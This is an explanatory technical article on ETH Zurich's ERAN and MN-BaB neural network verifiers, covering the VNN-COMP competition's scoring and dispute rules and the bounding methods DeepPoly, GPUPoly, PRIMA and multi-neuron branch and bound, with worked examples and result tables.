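# ETH Zurich's ERAN and MN-BaB verifiers in VNN-COMP

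## What do neural network verifiers prove, and how does VNN-COMP score them?

ERAN and MN-BaB are neural network verifiers, programs that try to prove that a network satisfies a property on every input in a given region, or to find an input that violates it. Both come from Martin Vechev's Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems (SRI) Lab at ETH Zurich. ERAN, the ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks, implements a series of papers that Vechev wrote from 2018 onwards with Gagandeep Singh, Timon Gehr, Markus Püschel and others. The lab lists Mark Niklas Müller as ERAN's lead contact. Müller, Gehr and Vechev also worked on MN-BaB, short for multi-neuron constraint guided branch and bound. ERAN shared third place in the 2021 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) with OVAL, a verifier from the University of Oxford. MN-BaB came second in 2022.

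### The verification problem

A verification problem consists of a network N, a pre-condition φ that describes the allowed inputs, and a post-condition ψ that describes the acceptable outputs. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, write the claim to be proved as

∀x: x ⊨ φ ⇒ N(x) ⊨ ψ

The property holds if every input that meets the pre-condition φ gives an output that meets the post-condition ψ. A single counterexample, an input that meets φ but whose output violates ψ, is enough to disprove it. The competition's files state each problem as a description of a counterexample, so "SAT" (satisfiable) in the results means that a counterexample exists and the property fails, while "UNSAT" means that none exists and the property holds.

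Many of the competition's problems concern image classifiers. Such a network takes a list of pixel values x, computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest. The pre-condition covers every image x′ in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε, written ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε. The post-condition requires the correct class t to score higher than every other class, written y_t > y_i for every i ≠ t. One 2021 benchmark used images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. For one of its two networks, ε was 2/255, or two steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255.

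The other classic example comes from aviation. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 small networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers describing the aircraft and a nearby intruder, and returns a score for each of five possible pieces of advice. The advice with the lowest score is the network's choice. One rule they proved is that the network must never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close and on a collision course. Here φ is the set of such encounters, and ψ says that the clear-of-conflict score is not the lowest of the five.

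Testing cannot prove claims of this kind because there are too many inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If each can change by up to two steps in either direction, the region contains up to 5^3072 distinct images, a number with more than 2,000 digits, and the formal claim also covers all the fractional values in between. Adversarial attacks are a better kind of test because they follow the network's gradient towards a wrong answer instead of sampling at random. A successful attack disproves the property, but the property may still be false if the attack fails.

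In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) produced such cases on purpose. They trained 26 networks to misclassify chosen inputs and to resist attacks everywhere else in the region, then threw out every case in which a stronger attack found a counterexample, leaving 206 planted counterexamples. A developer who relied on those attacks would have wrongly called the network robust in all 206 cases.

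### Why exact proof is expensive

A proof has to reason about the whole region at once, and the activation function makes this hard. A ReLU neuron with input z outputs max(0, z), so it passes z through when z is positive (active) and outputs zero when z is negative (inactive). The neuron is linear in either state. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the whole network is a linear function, and checking a linear property of it is routine.

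Fixing the states can take a lot of computation. Katz and colleagues explain that a naive solver may have to split a problem with n ReLUs into 2^n sub-problems. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which would give 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, sub-problems. Katz and colleagues also proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

In practice, most of those cases never arise. If a verifier can show that a neuron's input stays between, say, 2 and 5 over the whole region, the neuron is always active. Such a neuron is called stable and needs no split. If the verifier can only show that the input stays between −2 and 3, the neuron is unstable, and each unstable neuron can double the number of cases. The amount of computation a proof needs therefore depends heavily on how tightly the verifier can bound the values inside the network,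 and most of the ETH group's work concerns that step.

### Sound and complete verifiers

*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022), which introduced MN-BaB, defines a method as sound if every property it proves holds, and complete if it can prove every property that holds. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always gives up never proves anything false. Given enough time, a complete verifier always determines whether the property holds.

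Incomplete methods compute a relaxation, a simpler set that contains every value the network can take. If every value in the relaxation meets the post-condition, the network does too. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the values that violate the post-condition may belong only to the relaxation.

A toy network shows the difference. Its one input x lies between −1 and 1, and its output is max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which equals the absolute value of x. The property "the output is below 1.5" is therefore true. A crude method that bounds each ReLU separately finds that each lies between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2, and the method cannot rule out a violation. Splitting on the sign of x proves the property. If x is at least 0, the second ReLU outputs zero and the total is x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first ReLU outputs zero and the total is −x, which is also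 at most 1. This one split decided both neurons, which is why a verifier typically needs fewer than the worst-case 2^n cases.

Complete verifiers handle this case-splitting differently. ERAN can run as an incomplete verifier or, in its complete mode, pass its bounds to a solver for mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), an exact but computationally demanding encoding of the on and off states. MN-BaB uses branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases, bounds each, and splits the undecided ones again. It is complete only for activation functions made of straight pieces, such as ReLU, because splitting a smooth curve such as the sigmoid never makes it linear.

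Soundness on paper also differs from soundness in a running program, because proofs assume exact real numbers and computers round. Brix and colleagues judged that few or none of the competing tools were sound once rounding is taken into account. ERAN came closer than most. According to its team's description in Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021), *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, it accounted for rounding errors everywhere except in the external solver. The scoring rules gave no credit for this precaution, which took four times as many operations, in 64-bit arithmetic that runs up to 16 times slower than 32-bit on some graphics processors (GPUs).

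### The competition's rules

Researchers founded VNN-COMP in 2020 because published verifiers had become hard to compare. Authors tended to pick their own test problems and tune their methods to them. The first edition was a friendly competition with no winner, and teams ran their tools on their own computers, which had from 4 to 40 processors. From 2021 the organisers ran every tool themselves and required networks in ONNX format and properties in VNN-LIB format. Each team chose a rented Amazon machine, either a CPU-focused one or one with a GPU, at about three dollars an hour. The 2022 edition offered a wider choice of machines at roughly the same price.

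VNN-COMP scores verifiers on individual instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Related instances form a benchmark, and the time limits within a benchmark could total at most six hours. In 2021 the participating teams proposed the benchmarks. In 2022 outsiders, including companies, could also propose them if a participating team endorsed the proposal.

Teams could tune their tools separately for each benchmark. To stop them from tuning to individual instances, the organisers encouraged benchmark authors in 2021 to supply a script that generated new random instances for the final run, and made this compulsory in 2022. Even so, the scores measure how a verifier performs when its own developers configure it for a type of problem they have already seen. The MN-BaB team, for example, chose the tool's mode of operation by hand for each benchmark or type of network.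 Brix and colleagues warn that performance can vary significantly with such settings and that an outsider may struggle to choose them well.

The points per instance were nearly the same in both years:

| Result | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct "holds" | +10 | +10 |
| Correct "violated" | +10, or +1 if a simple attack also finds a counterexample | +10 |
| Wrong answer | −100 | −100 |
| No answer within the time limit | 0 | 0 |
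| Bonus for the fastest and second-fastest tool | +2 and +1 | +2 and +1 |

One wrong answer cancels the points from ten right ones, so without bonuses, a tool that guessed would gain points only if it were right more than ten times in eleven. A complete verifier that runs out of time scores zero, as does an incomplete one that gives up. On one ACAS Xu instance in 2021, the verifier nnenum proved the property in 6.4 seconds and received 12 points. The runner-up took 10.5 seconds and received 11, and the slower tools that finished received 10 each. The scoring treated times within 0.2 seconds of each other as equal and rounded times under one second up to one second.

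Before comparing times, the organisers subtracted each tool's start-up time, because loading the software and acquiring a GPU can take about five seconds, while some instances take less than one. They estimated start-up time from the tool's fastest run, and included trivially small networks for this purpose. In 2021 this method penalised tools that used a GPU on only some runs, including ERAN, because the fastest run came from the mode that started faster. Bak and colleagues therefore published a second ranking that corrected for the mode each tool had used.

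The organisers then converted points into a benchmark score: a tool's points on a benchmark as a percentage of the best tool's points there. The final result is the sum of these percentages, so a benchmark with 20 instances weighs as much as one with 200. An invented example with two tools and no speed bonuses shows the effect:

| Benchmark | Tool X: points | Tool Y: points | Tool X: score | Tool Y: score |
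|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 700 | 100 | 70 |
| B | 200 | 140 | 100 | 70 |
| C | does not run | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 1,200 | 890 | 200 | 240 |

Tool Y wins even though tool X beats it on every benchmark where both run and has collected far more points. Tool Y solved only five instances of benchmark C, but no other tool solved any, so those five earned it the full score of 100 for that benchmark. Brix and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking is biased towards tools that support every benchmark. They defend this as an incentive to build verifiers that carry over to new problems, but concede that it may deter new teams. The bias also appears in real results. In 2022, FastBATLLNN, a verifier built for one special kind of network, had the best score on the only benchmark it entered but finished ninth of eleven overall.

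Normalisation also limits the penalty for wrong answers, because a negative total on a benchmark counts as 0%. Marabou, a verifier from a team that includes Stanford and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, scored −2,260 points on one 2021 benchmark. It received 0% for that benchmark, and its scores on the others were unaffected.

### Disputed answers

For most instances nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the organisers had to work out which answers were wrong. In 2021 tools reported only a verdict, without a counterexample, and Bak and colleagues judged conflicting answers by comparing the tools' results. They considered two methods. Under voting, the majority answer was treated as correct. Under "odd-one-out", an answer was treated as wrong only if a single tool disagreed with all the others, and the instance did not count if only two tools had finished and they disagreed, or if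 at least two tools gave each answer. The later review by Brix and colleagues mentions only voting, but the benchmark tables in the 2021 report use odd-one-out. This choice was one reason ERAN and OVAL shared third place.

Both methods can penalise a correct answer. If four verifiers wrongly report that a property holds and a fifth finds a genuine counterexample, the fifth loses 100 points under either method and the other four gain 10 each. Bak and colleagues acknowledged this problem and proposed a fix, which the organisers adopted the following year.

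The remedy relies on counterexamples being easy to check by running the network once and looking at the output. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) sets out the 2022 rules, which required a tool that reported a violation to prove it with a counterexample. If the counterexample was valid, every tool that had answered "holds" was wrong. If the tool did not supply a valid one, it received the 100-point penalty itself. The organisers applied this strictly, penalising the eventual winner, α,β-CROWN, on an instance where its answer was right but its software had failed to save the counterexample file. The rule also exposed errors by CGDTest, which gave 41 incorrect results and often reported "holds" where other tools had found counterexamples.

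A "holds" answer came with no comparable evidence to check. It counted as correct and earned 10 points if no other tool produced a counterexample. On a benchmark where no tool finds a violation, a program that immediately printed "holds" for every instance would earn full marks and the speed bonus.

Something close to this happened in 2023 on a benchmark of vision transformers, a newer type of image network. No participant found a counterexample, and Marabou reported that every property held. The α,β-CROWN team then discovered that Marabou's results were unsound. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) report in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* that the fault appeared in Marabou's use of Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, which could report that no counterexample existed where one was expected. Zhou and colleagues cite the episode as a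 reason for planting counterexamples in SoundnessBench, which they used to find bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, another leading verifier.

The organisers raised the penalty for a wrong answer to 150 points in 2023 and dropped the speed bonus. But the penalty applies only when somebody finds a counterexample. The more thorough solution is for each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still list this as a longer-term goal in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

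## How does ERAN bound a network's outputs?

ERAN pushes the whole input region through the network and over-approximates the neurons' possible values at each layer. This approach comes from abstract interpretation, a program analysis technique that runs a program on sets of values instead of single values. A verifier's abstract domain is the kind of set it uses, together with the rules for pushing that set through each type of layer.

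Vechev's group brought abstract interpretation to neural networks in 2018 with a verifier named AI2, which used existing general-purpose domains. General polyhedra, which allow any number of linear inequalities, did not scale to larger networks. Zonotopes, which describe each neuron's value as a centre plus multiples of shared error terms ranging from −1 to 1, needed less computation but lost too much precision. DeepZ, published later that year, kept zonotopes but added rules designed for ReLU and the smooth activation functions sigmoid and tanh. DeepPoly followed in January 2019 with a new domain built for neural networks. ERAN collects these analyses in one program, and ETH Zurich asks researchers who want to compare their work with AI2 to use ERAN instead.

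### DeepPoly's rules

In DeepPoly, every neuron has a numeric interval and two linear bounds, one lower and one upper, written in terms of the values of earlier neurons. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) gives a rule for computing these bounds for each type of layer.

Layers that only multiply, add and shift values are easy, because the layer's own formula serves as both bounds and nothing is lost. The rule for a stable ReLU is also exact. Precision is lost only at an unstable ReLU, where l is negative and u is positive. The upper bound there is the straight line through the two end points of the ReLU's graph:

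ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

DeepPoly bounds a ReLU from below with either the line 0 or the line x. For an input range from l to u, with l < 0 < u, the relaxation is a triangle. Its area is u(u − l)/2 if the lower line is 0, and −l(u − l)/2 if it is x. DeepPoly chooses the smaller triangle, so it uses 0 when u ≤ −l and x otherwise. For an input range from −1 to 3, the lower line is x, the upper line is 0.75(x + 1) and the area is 2. DeepZ has to use parallel lines, which enclose an area of 3 for the same neuron.

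Keeping both lower lines would be more precise, but a neuron that adds up p unstable ReLUs would then have 2^p lower bounds, one for each way of choosing one line per ReLU.

DeepPoly computes the numeric intervals by back-substitution. To find a neuron's upper limit, it starts with the neuron's formula in terms of the previous layer. It then replaces each term with a bound from one layer further back, using the upper bound if the term's coefficient is positive and the lower bound if it is negative. It repeats this until only the network's inputs remain, then inserts their largest or smallest values. It finds lower limits the same way, with these choices reversed.

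DeepPoly inserts numbers only at the end, which lets terms cancel. The toy network in the previous section computed max(0, x) + max(0, −x) for x between −1 and 1, and separate intervals for the two ReLUs gave an upper limit of 2. DeepPoly bounds the ReLUs from above with the lines (x + 1)/2 and (−x + 1)/2. The x terms cancel when these are added, leaving an upper limit of 1, which is the true maximum. DeepPoly therefore proves that the output stays below 1.5 without splitting the problem into cases.

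### An example with two inputs

The bound is not always exact. Singh and colleagues illustrate their method on a small network that begins as follows, with both inputs x1 and x2 between −1 and 1:

- x3 = x1 + x2
- x4 = x1 − x2
- y = ReLU(x3) + ReLU(x4)

Both x3 and x4 range from −2 to 2. With intervals alone, each ReLU outputs at most 2, so y is at most 4. DeepPoly's upper line for each ReLU is half its input plus 1, and back-substitution gives

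y ≤ (0.5·x3 + 1) + (0.5·x4 + 1) = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

The true maximum is 2. If both ReLUs are active, y equals 2·x1, which is at most 2. If only one is active, y equals x3 or x4, and neither exceeds 2.

No choice of lines can lower the bound from 3 to the true maximum of 2 if each ReLU has a separate convex relaxation that depends only on its own input. Any such relaxation of ReLU(x3) must contain the points (−2, 0) and (2, 2), because the network can produce both. A convex set that contains two points also contains the line between them, which here passes through (1, 1.5). The same holds for x4. When x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, x3 and x4 both equal 1, and the relaxation allows each ReLU to output 1.5 instead of the true value of 1, so the sum can reach 3.

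Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, measured how much this limit matters in practice. They used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds that relaxations of this type can give on image classifiers, but these were only slightly better than the bounds from a method that needs much less computation. The smallest image change that an attack found to fool the network was still 1.5 to 5 times larger than the largest change the relaxation could prove harmless. Some of that gap may come from weak attacks, but Salman and colleagues concluded that relaxations of this type face an inherent barrier.

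Two methods overcome this limit. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020), Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues still relax one ReLU at a time, but in terms of all the values that feed into it. In the example, ReLU(x1 + x2) is at most 1 + x2 and ReLU(x1 − x2) is at most 1 − x2. These bounds add up to the exact answer of 2. The ETH group instead developed multi-neuron constraints, which relax several ReLUs together.

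Back-substitution also matters at the last step, when the verifier compares the scores of two classes. In the rest of Singh and colleagues' network, one score lies between 1 and 5.5 and the other between 0 and 2. These ranges overlap, so they do not show which class wins. DeepPoly treats the difference between the scores as one more neuron and applies back-substitution to it. A term that appears in both scores cancels, and the difference lies between 1 and 4, which proves that the first class always wins.

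### CROWN

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced an equivalent method, CROWN, two months before DeepPoly appeared. CROWN uses the same upper line, the same area-based choice of lower line and the same substitution back to the inputs. Salman and colleagues compared the two methods' formulas and found that they give numerically identical bounds. CROWN later became the core of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won VNN-COMP in 2022.

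DeepPoly's and CROWN's ReLU rules differ only in a tie, when u equals −l and both triangles have the same area. DeepPoly then uses 0 as the lower line and CROWN uses x. Both ReLUs in the example above are ties. The upper limit is 3 under either rule, but DeepPoly's lower lines give y ≥ 0, while CROWN's give y ≥ 2·x1, which can be as low as −2. Exact ties should be rare in a trained network with irregular weights.

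### How well DeepPoly worked

Singh and colleagues tested DeepPoly on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. They took the first 100 test images from each and kept those that the network classified correctly. They then tried to prove that no change of up to ε per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, could alter the classification. The comparison covered AI2, DeepZ and Fast-Lin, an earlier method with the same precision as DeepZ on fully connected ReLU networks. On the smallest MNIST network, DeepPoly was both the fastest and the most precise of the four. On the larger networks they compared it only with DeepZ:

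| Network | Hidden neurons | ε | Proved by DeepZ | Proved by DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,810 | 0.01 | 46% | 69% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 4,106 | 0.01 | 58% | 79% |
| MNIST, sigmoid | 3,010 | 0.03 | 23% | 80% |
| MNIST, tanh | 3,010 | 0.015 | 1% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 7,178 | 0.001 | 64% | 84% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 78% |
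| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 43% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,464 | 0.008 | 33% | 40% |

The advantage was large on fully connected networks, where DeepPoly was also up to seven times faster. It was much smaller on convolutional networks, in which each neuron sees only a small patch of the layer before. DeepPoly was also slower on these networks, taking 331 seconds per image in the last row against 46 for DeepZ. In a few of Singh and colleagues' results, DeepZ proved slightly more, although they write that DeepPoly was always more precise than its competitors. DeepZ can do better because choosing the smallest triangle at each neuron does not guarantee the tightest bound at the output. A later extension of CROWN, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes of the lower lines by gradient descent to tighten the final bound.

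The percentages do not show how many robust images DeepPoly missed, since some of the unproved images may have had real counterexamples.

Singh and colleagues also proved robustness to rotations that blend neighbouring pixels, which they believed nobody had done before. They showed that a network classified one image of a 3 correctly at every angle from −45 to 65 degrees, even when each pixel also changed by up to 0.001. A single relaxation for the whole range of angles was too loose to prove this, so they cut the range into 220 pieces and split each piece into 300 smaller ones to compute its pixel limits. The whole process took about eight minutes.

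DeepPoly is still in use. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) places it between interval bounds, which are faster but looser, and α-CROWN, which is slower but tighter.

### Tightening the bounds with solvers

When DeepPoly's bounds are too loose, ERAN can spend more time on individual neurons. Back-substitution uses one fixed lower line at each ReLU. A linear programming (LP) solver can instead keep both lower lines and find the largest and smallest values of a neuron's input that satisfy all the inequalities. The resulting bounds are at least as tight, but ERAN has to run the solver twice for every neuron it refines.

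A MILP solver goes further by describing the ReLU exactly. For a ReLU with input x, output r and range l to u, the standard encoding adds a variable a that must be either 0 or 1:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ x, r ≤ u·a, r ≤ x − l(1 − a)

Setting a = 1 forces r = x, the active state, and a = 0 forces r = 0, the inactive state. The solver may have to search through many combinations of these variables, which is why MILP takes much more computation than LP.

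In the two-input example, LP still gives an upper limit of 3 for y because it relaxes each ReLU separately, while MILP gives 2. If the next layer contained ReLU(y − 2.5), DeepPoly and LP would treat that neuron as unstable, since their bounds allow its input to reach 0.5. With the MILP bound, the input is at most −0.5, so the neuron is always inactive and its relaxation is exact, which can tighten the bounds in every later layer.

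By default, ERAN limits its LP and MILP solvers to one second each. For fully connected networks, ETH Zurich recommends refining neuron by neuron with limits of ten seconds. For convolutional networks, it recommends a MILP encoding of only the last one or two layers, with at most 100 neurons encoded exactly. Because of the time limits, ERAN may prove a property on a fast processor but not on a slow one.

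ERAN's complete mode can start from either DeepPoly's or DeepZ's bounds. ETH Zurich reports that this mode's average time on the ACAS Xu networks ranges from 1.1 seconds for one property, across all 45 networks, to 111 seconds for another that applies to a single network.

### GPUPoly

Back-substitution is DeepPoly's most expensive step. ERAN repeats it for every layer, each time going all the way back to the input, so for a network with n layers of N neurons the cost grows with n²·N³. Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, introduced GPUPoly, which performs the same analysis on a graphics processor. (The first author is Christoph Müller, not the Mark Niklas Müller who leads ERAN.)

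Each step of back-substitution is a matrix multiplication, which suits a GPU, but standard software ran out of memory on medium-sized networks. Most matrix entries in convolutional layers are zero, so GPUPoly works out in advance which earlier neurons can affect a given neuron and stores only those. It also runs a quick interval analysis first and stops back-substitution for any neuron already known to be stable, since the ReLU rule is exact there and more precision would not help.

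GPUPoly proved the same properties as the processor version of DeepPoly on 500 test images per network, but in far less time:

| Network | Training | DeepPoly, median | GPUPoly, median | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | Normal | 8.3 s | 9.06 ms | about 900 |
| MNIST, ConvSuper | Normal | 271 s | 266 ms | about 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | Normal | 15 s | 8.04 ms | about 1,900 |
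| MNIST, ConvBig | For provability | 12 s | 0.54 ms | about 22,000 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | For provability | 38 s | 0.73 ms | about 52,000 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | For provability | 309 s | 4.54 ms | about 68,000 |

The speed-ups in the last column are calculated from the medians. For normally trained networks, the paper's text gives only "up to 250x", which does not match the runtimes it reports.

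The largest gains come from networks trained to be easy to verify, because most of their neurons are stable and GPUPoly can stop early. On one such network, with 34 layers and almost a million neurons, the median time was 34.5 milliseconds. A smaller network of 558,000 neurons, trained to resist attacks but not to be easy to verify, took 397 seconds. In their poster of the same title, Serre, Müller and colleagues report no speed-up over DeepPoly for networks trained like the smaller one. Early stopping occasionally fails even on the easy networks, and the medians do not reflect these slow cases.

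CROWN-IBP, an earlier GPU method that relies more heavily on intervals, was over 2,000 times faster than GPUPoly on some normally trained networks. But it proved no properties on any of the three such networks that Müller and Serre's team tested, while GPUPoly proved 20,695 of about 25,000.

### Rounding errors

Rounding can affect all of these bounds. It can make a result depend on the order of operations, as an example from Serre and colleagues shows. In 32-bit arithmetic, a computer can store both 1 and 2^−24 (about 0.00000006), but not their sum, which it rounds to 1. So (2^−24 + 1) − 1 comes out as 0, while 2^−24 + (1 − 1) comes out as 2^−24.

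Such errors can invalidate a proof. Suppose the correct class's score can fall 0.00000002 below another class's score somewhere in the region. If rounding raises the verifier's lower bound on the score difference from just below zero to just above it, the verifier will wrongly report that the property holds. Researchers have built networks that exploit such errors to make verifiers give wrong results.

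To guard against rounding errors, ERAN replaces each coefficient in its linear bounds with a small interval, always rounding the lower end down and the upper end up so that the interval contains the true value. GPUPoly also widens the terms of every sum slightly to cover errors that may occur when the network runs, including those caused by adding numbers in a different order.

Bak and colleagues listed ERAN as the only one of the twelve tools in the 2021 competition with sound arithmetic, but only "up to the LP solver". The LP and MILP steps run in Gurobi, whose internal rounding ERAN does not control, so proofs that depend on a solver's result lack the full protection against rounding errors that proofs using only DeepPoly or GPUPoly have. Bak and colleagues reported that the 64-bit arithmetic and the extra interval operations together caused a slowdown of up to 64 times.

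Even careful interval arithmetic may not bound the outputs of a deployed network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out that a verifier evaluates a sum in one order, while the deployed network may use another and get a slightly different result. DeepPoly's linear bounds don't help with a plain sum of inputs, because they reduce to ordinary interval arithmetic. GPUPoly widens sums, which is meant to address this problem.

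## What did MN-BaB add to ERAN's methods?

MN-BaB used the most precise relaxation in ERAN, the multi-neuron constraints of a method called PRIMA, inside a branch-and-bound search that runs on a GPU. ERAN's entry in the 2021 competition already used PRIMA. MN-BaB added the search, a fast way to compute bounds from the constraints, and new rules for choosing which neuron to split.

### Relaxing several neurons together

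In the two-input example, x3 = x1 + x2 and x4 = x1 − x2, with both inputs between −1 and 1. The output is y = r3 + r4, where r3 = ReLU(x3) and r4 = ReLU(x4). Relaxing each ReLU separately ignores that x3 and x4 cannot both be large, so it gives an upper bound of 3 for y instead of the true maximum of 2.

Singh, Ganvir and colleagues use the same two neurons to explain kPoly, which they introduced in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (2019). kPoly first bounds the inputs jointly. Here x3 + x4 = 2·x1 and x3 − x4 = 2·x2, so both lie between −2 and 2, and the point (x3, x4) must lie in a diamond. kPoly then computes the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains every combination of x3, x4, r3 and r4 that the diamond allows. One of the inequalities describing this hull is

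2·r3 + 2·r4 − x3 − x4 ≤ 2

This holds because 2·ReLU(x) − x = |x|, so the left side is |x3| + |x4|, which is at most 2 everywhere in the diamond. Rearranging gives r3 + r4 ≤ 1 + (x3 + x4)/2 = 1 + x1, so y is at most 2.

For a group of k neurons, kPoly bounds every nonzero linear combination of their inputs whose coefficients are −1, 0 or 1. There are 3^k − 1 of these, or 26 for three neurons. kPoly then splits the resulting set into up to 2^k pieces according to which neurons are active, computes the convex hull of the pieces, and passes the inequalities from all groups to an LP solver.

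Singh and colleagues verified 20 of 100 regions for a convolutional MNIST network when they relaxed each neuron separately, and 35 when they relaxed neurons jointly in groups. But computing the exact convex hull for a single group of four neurons can take several minutes.

*PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) replaced the exact hull with an approximation. It adds the neurons' outputs one at a time, so that each hull computation involves fewer dimensions. The result may be slightly larger than the exact hull but always contains it, which keeps the method sound. The hull algorithm handles a group of four ReLUs in under 50 milliseconds. Müller and colleagues found it better to use this speed to process many overlapping groups of three neurons than to enlarge the groups. PRIMA also covers sigmoid and tanh, for which exact hulls are impractical.

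The table shows how many regions each method proved for the first 1,000 test images and its average time per image. The limit is the number of images for which an attack found no counterexample.

| Network | DeepPoly | kPoly | PRIMA | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 × 100 | 160 (0.3 s) | 441 (307 s) | 510 (159 s) | 842 |
| MNIST, 8 × 200 | 259 (0.9 s) | 506 (464 s) | 624 (395 s) | 911 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall | 359 (4 s) | 399 (86 s) | 446 (13 s) | 482 |
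| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | 421 (43 s) | 459 (346 s) | 483 (176 s) | 613 |

The times come from different machines. On the two convolutional networks, PRIMA's runs also encoded part of the last layers exactly with MILP, while kPoly's did not, so the gain there may not come entirely from the better hulls.

With the constraints no longer the slow part, Müller and colleagues named the CPU-based LP solver as the main bottleneck. They suggested combining PRIMA's constraints with the GPU solver from β-CROWN, the branch-and-bound method in α,β-CROWN. MN-BaB implements much the same idea.

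### Why constraints alone are not enough

Larger groups give tighter relaxations, but even large groups do not make case-splitting unnecessary. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved that treating all the neurons in a layer together, and computing the best possible convex set for each layer, is still not enough to prove every true property.

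Their example has a first layer with two ReLU outputs, u1 and u2. Over the whole input region, (u1, u2) can reach the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the two line segments that extend from it along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which is at least 1 on this set. But any convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the output would be 0, so the relaxation cannot give a lower bound above 0.

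Mao and colleagues show that this error can be arbitrarily large, and that relaxations spanning any fixed number of layers have the same problem. They also found two ways to avoid it. One is to add ReLU neurons that leave the network's function unchanged, though this does not work for single-neuron relaxations. The other is to divide the input region into pieces, and multi-neuron relaxations need fewer pieces than single-neuron ones.

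Splitting on neurons also solves their example. If either ReLU is inactive, its output is 0 and its term alone contributes 1. If both are active, u1 + u2 is at most 1, so the two terms add up to at least 1.

### Branch and bound

When the first bound does not prove the property, MN-BaB splits the problem in two by the sign of an unstable ReLU's input, which removes that neuron's relaxation error from both subproblems. It drops the subproblems it can prove and splits the rest again until none are left or it finds a counterexample.

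Suppose the property in the two-input example is y < 2.5. With separate relaxations, the first bound is 3, which is not enough. The verifier splits on the sign of x3:

- If x3 ≤ 0, then r3 = 0 and y = r4, which is at most 2. This case is finished.
- If x3 ≥ 0, then r3 = x3. Relaxing r4 gives y ≤ x3 + 0.5·x4 + 1, which still reaches 3 when both inputs are 1. The verifier has to split again, on x4.
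  - If x4 ≤ 0, then y = x3, which is at most 2.
  - If x4 ≥ 0, then y = x3 + x4 = 2·x1, which is at most 2.

The proof ends with three cases and takes five bound computations. With the multi-neuron constraint, one bound computation is enough, though it is more demanding. In a blog post on MN-BaB, ETH SRI argues that the extra computation is worthwhile because the number of subproblems grows exponentially with search depth, so proving a subproblem a few levels earlier can avoid very many later ones.

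### How MN-BaB computes its bounds

MN-BaB rewrites each property as f(x) > 0 and looks for a positive lower bound on f. It uses back-substitution, as DeepPoly does, but adds multi-neuron and split constraints at every ReLU layer. The multi-neuron constraints have the form Pz + P̂ẑ − p ≤ 0, where ẑ is the layer's inputs and z its outputs. The split constraints have the form Sẑ ≤ 0, where S contains −1 for a neuron fixed as active and 1 for a neuron fixed as inactive.

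Suppose back-substitution has reached the bound f ≥ a·z + c. MN-BaB adds the multi-neuron constraints, each multiplied by a number γ ≥ 0:

f ≥ a·z + c + γ·(Pz + P̂ẑ − p)

It then replaces z with DeepPoly's linear bounds, written z = Dẑ + b, where the slopes α of the lower lines may take any value from 0 to 1. Finally it adds the split constraints, multiplied by numbers β ≥ 0. This gives a bound in terms of the layer's inputs:

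f ≥ [(a + γP)D + γP̂ + βS]·ẑ + (a + γP)·b − γ·p + c

Repeating these steps back to the input leaves a linear function a₀·x + c₀. If every pixel can move by up to ε from the original image x₀, the smallest value of that function is a₀·x₀ − ε‖a₀‖₁ + c₀, where ‖a₀‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The final bound is

min f(x) ≥ max over 0 ≤ α ≤ 1, β ≥ 0, γ ≥ 0 of (a₀·x₀ − ε‖a₀‖₁ + c₀)

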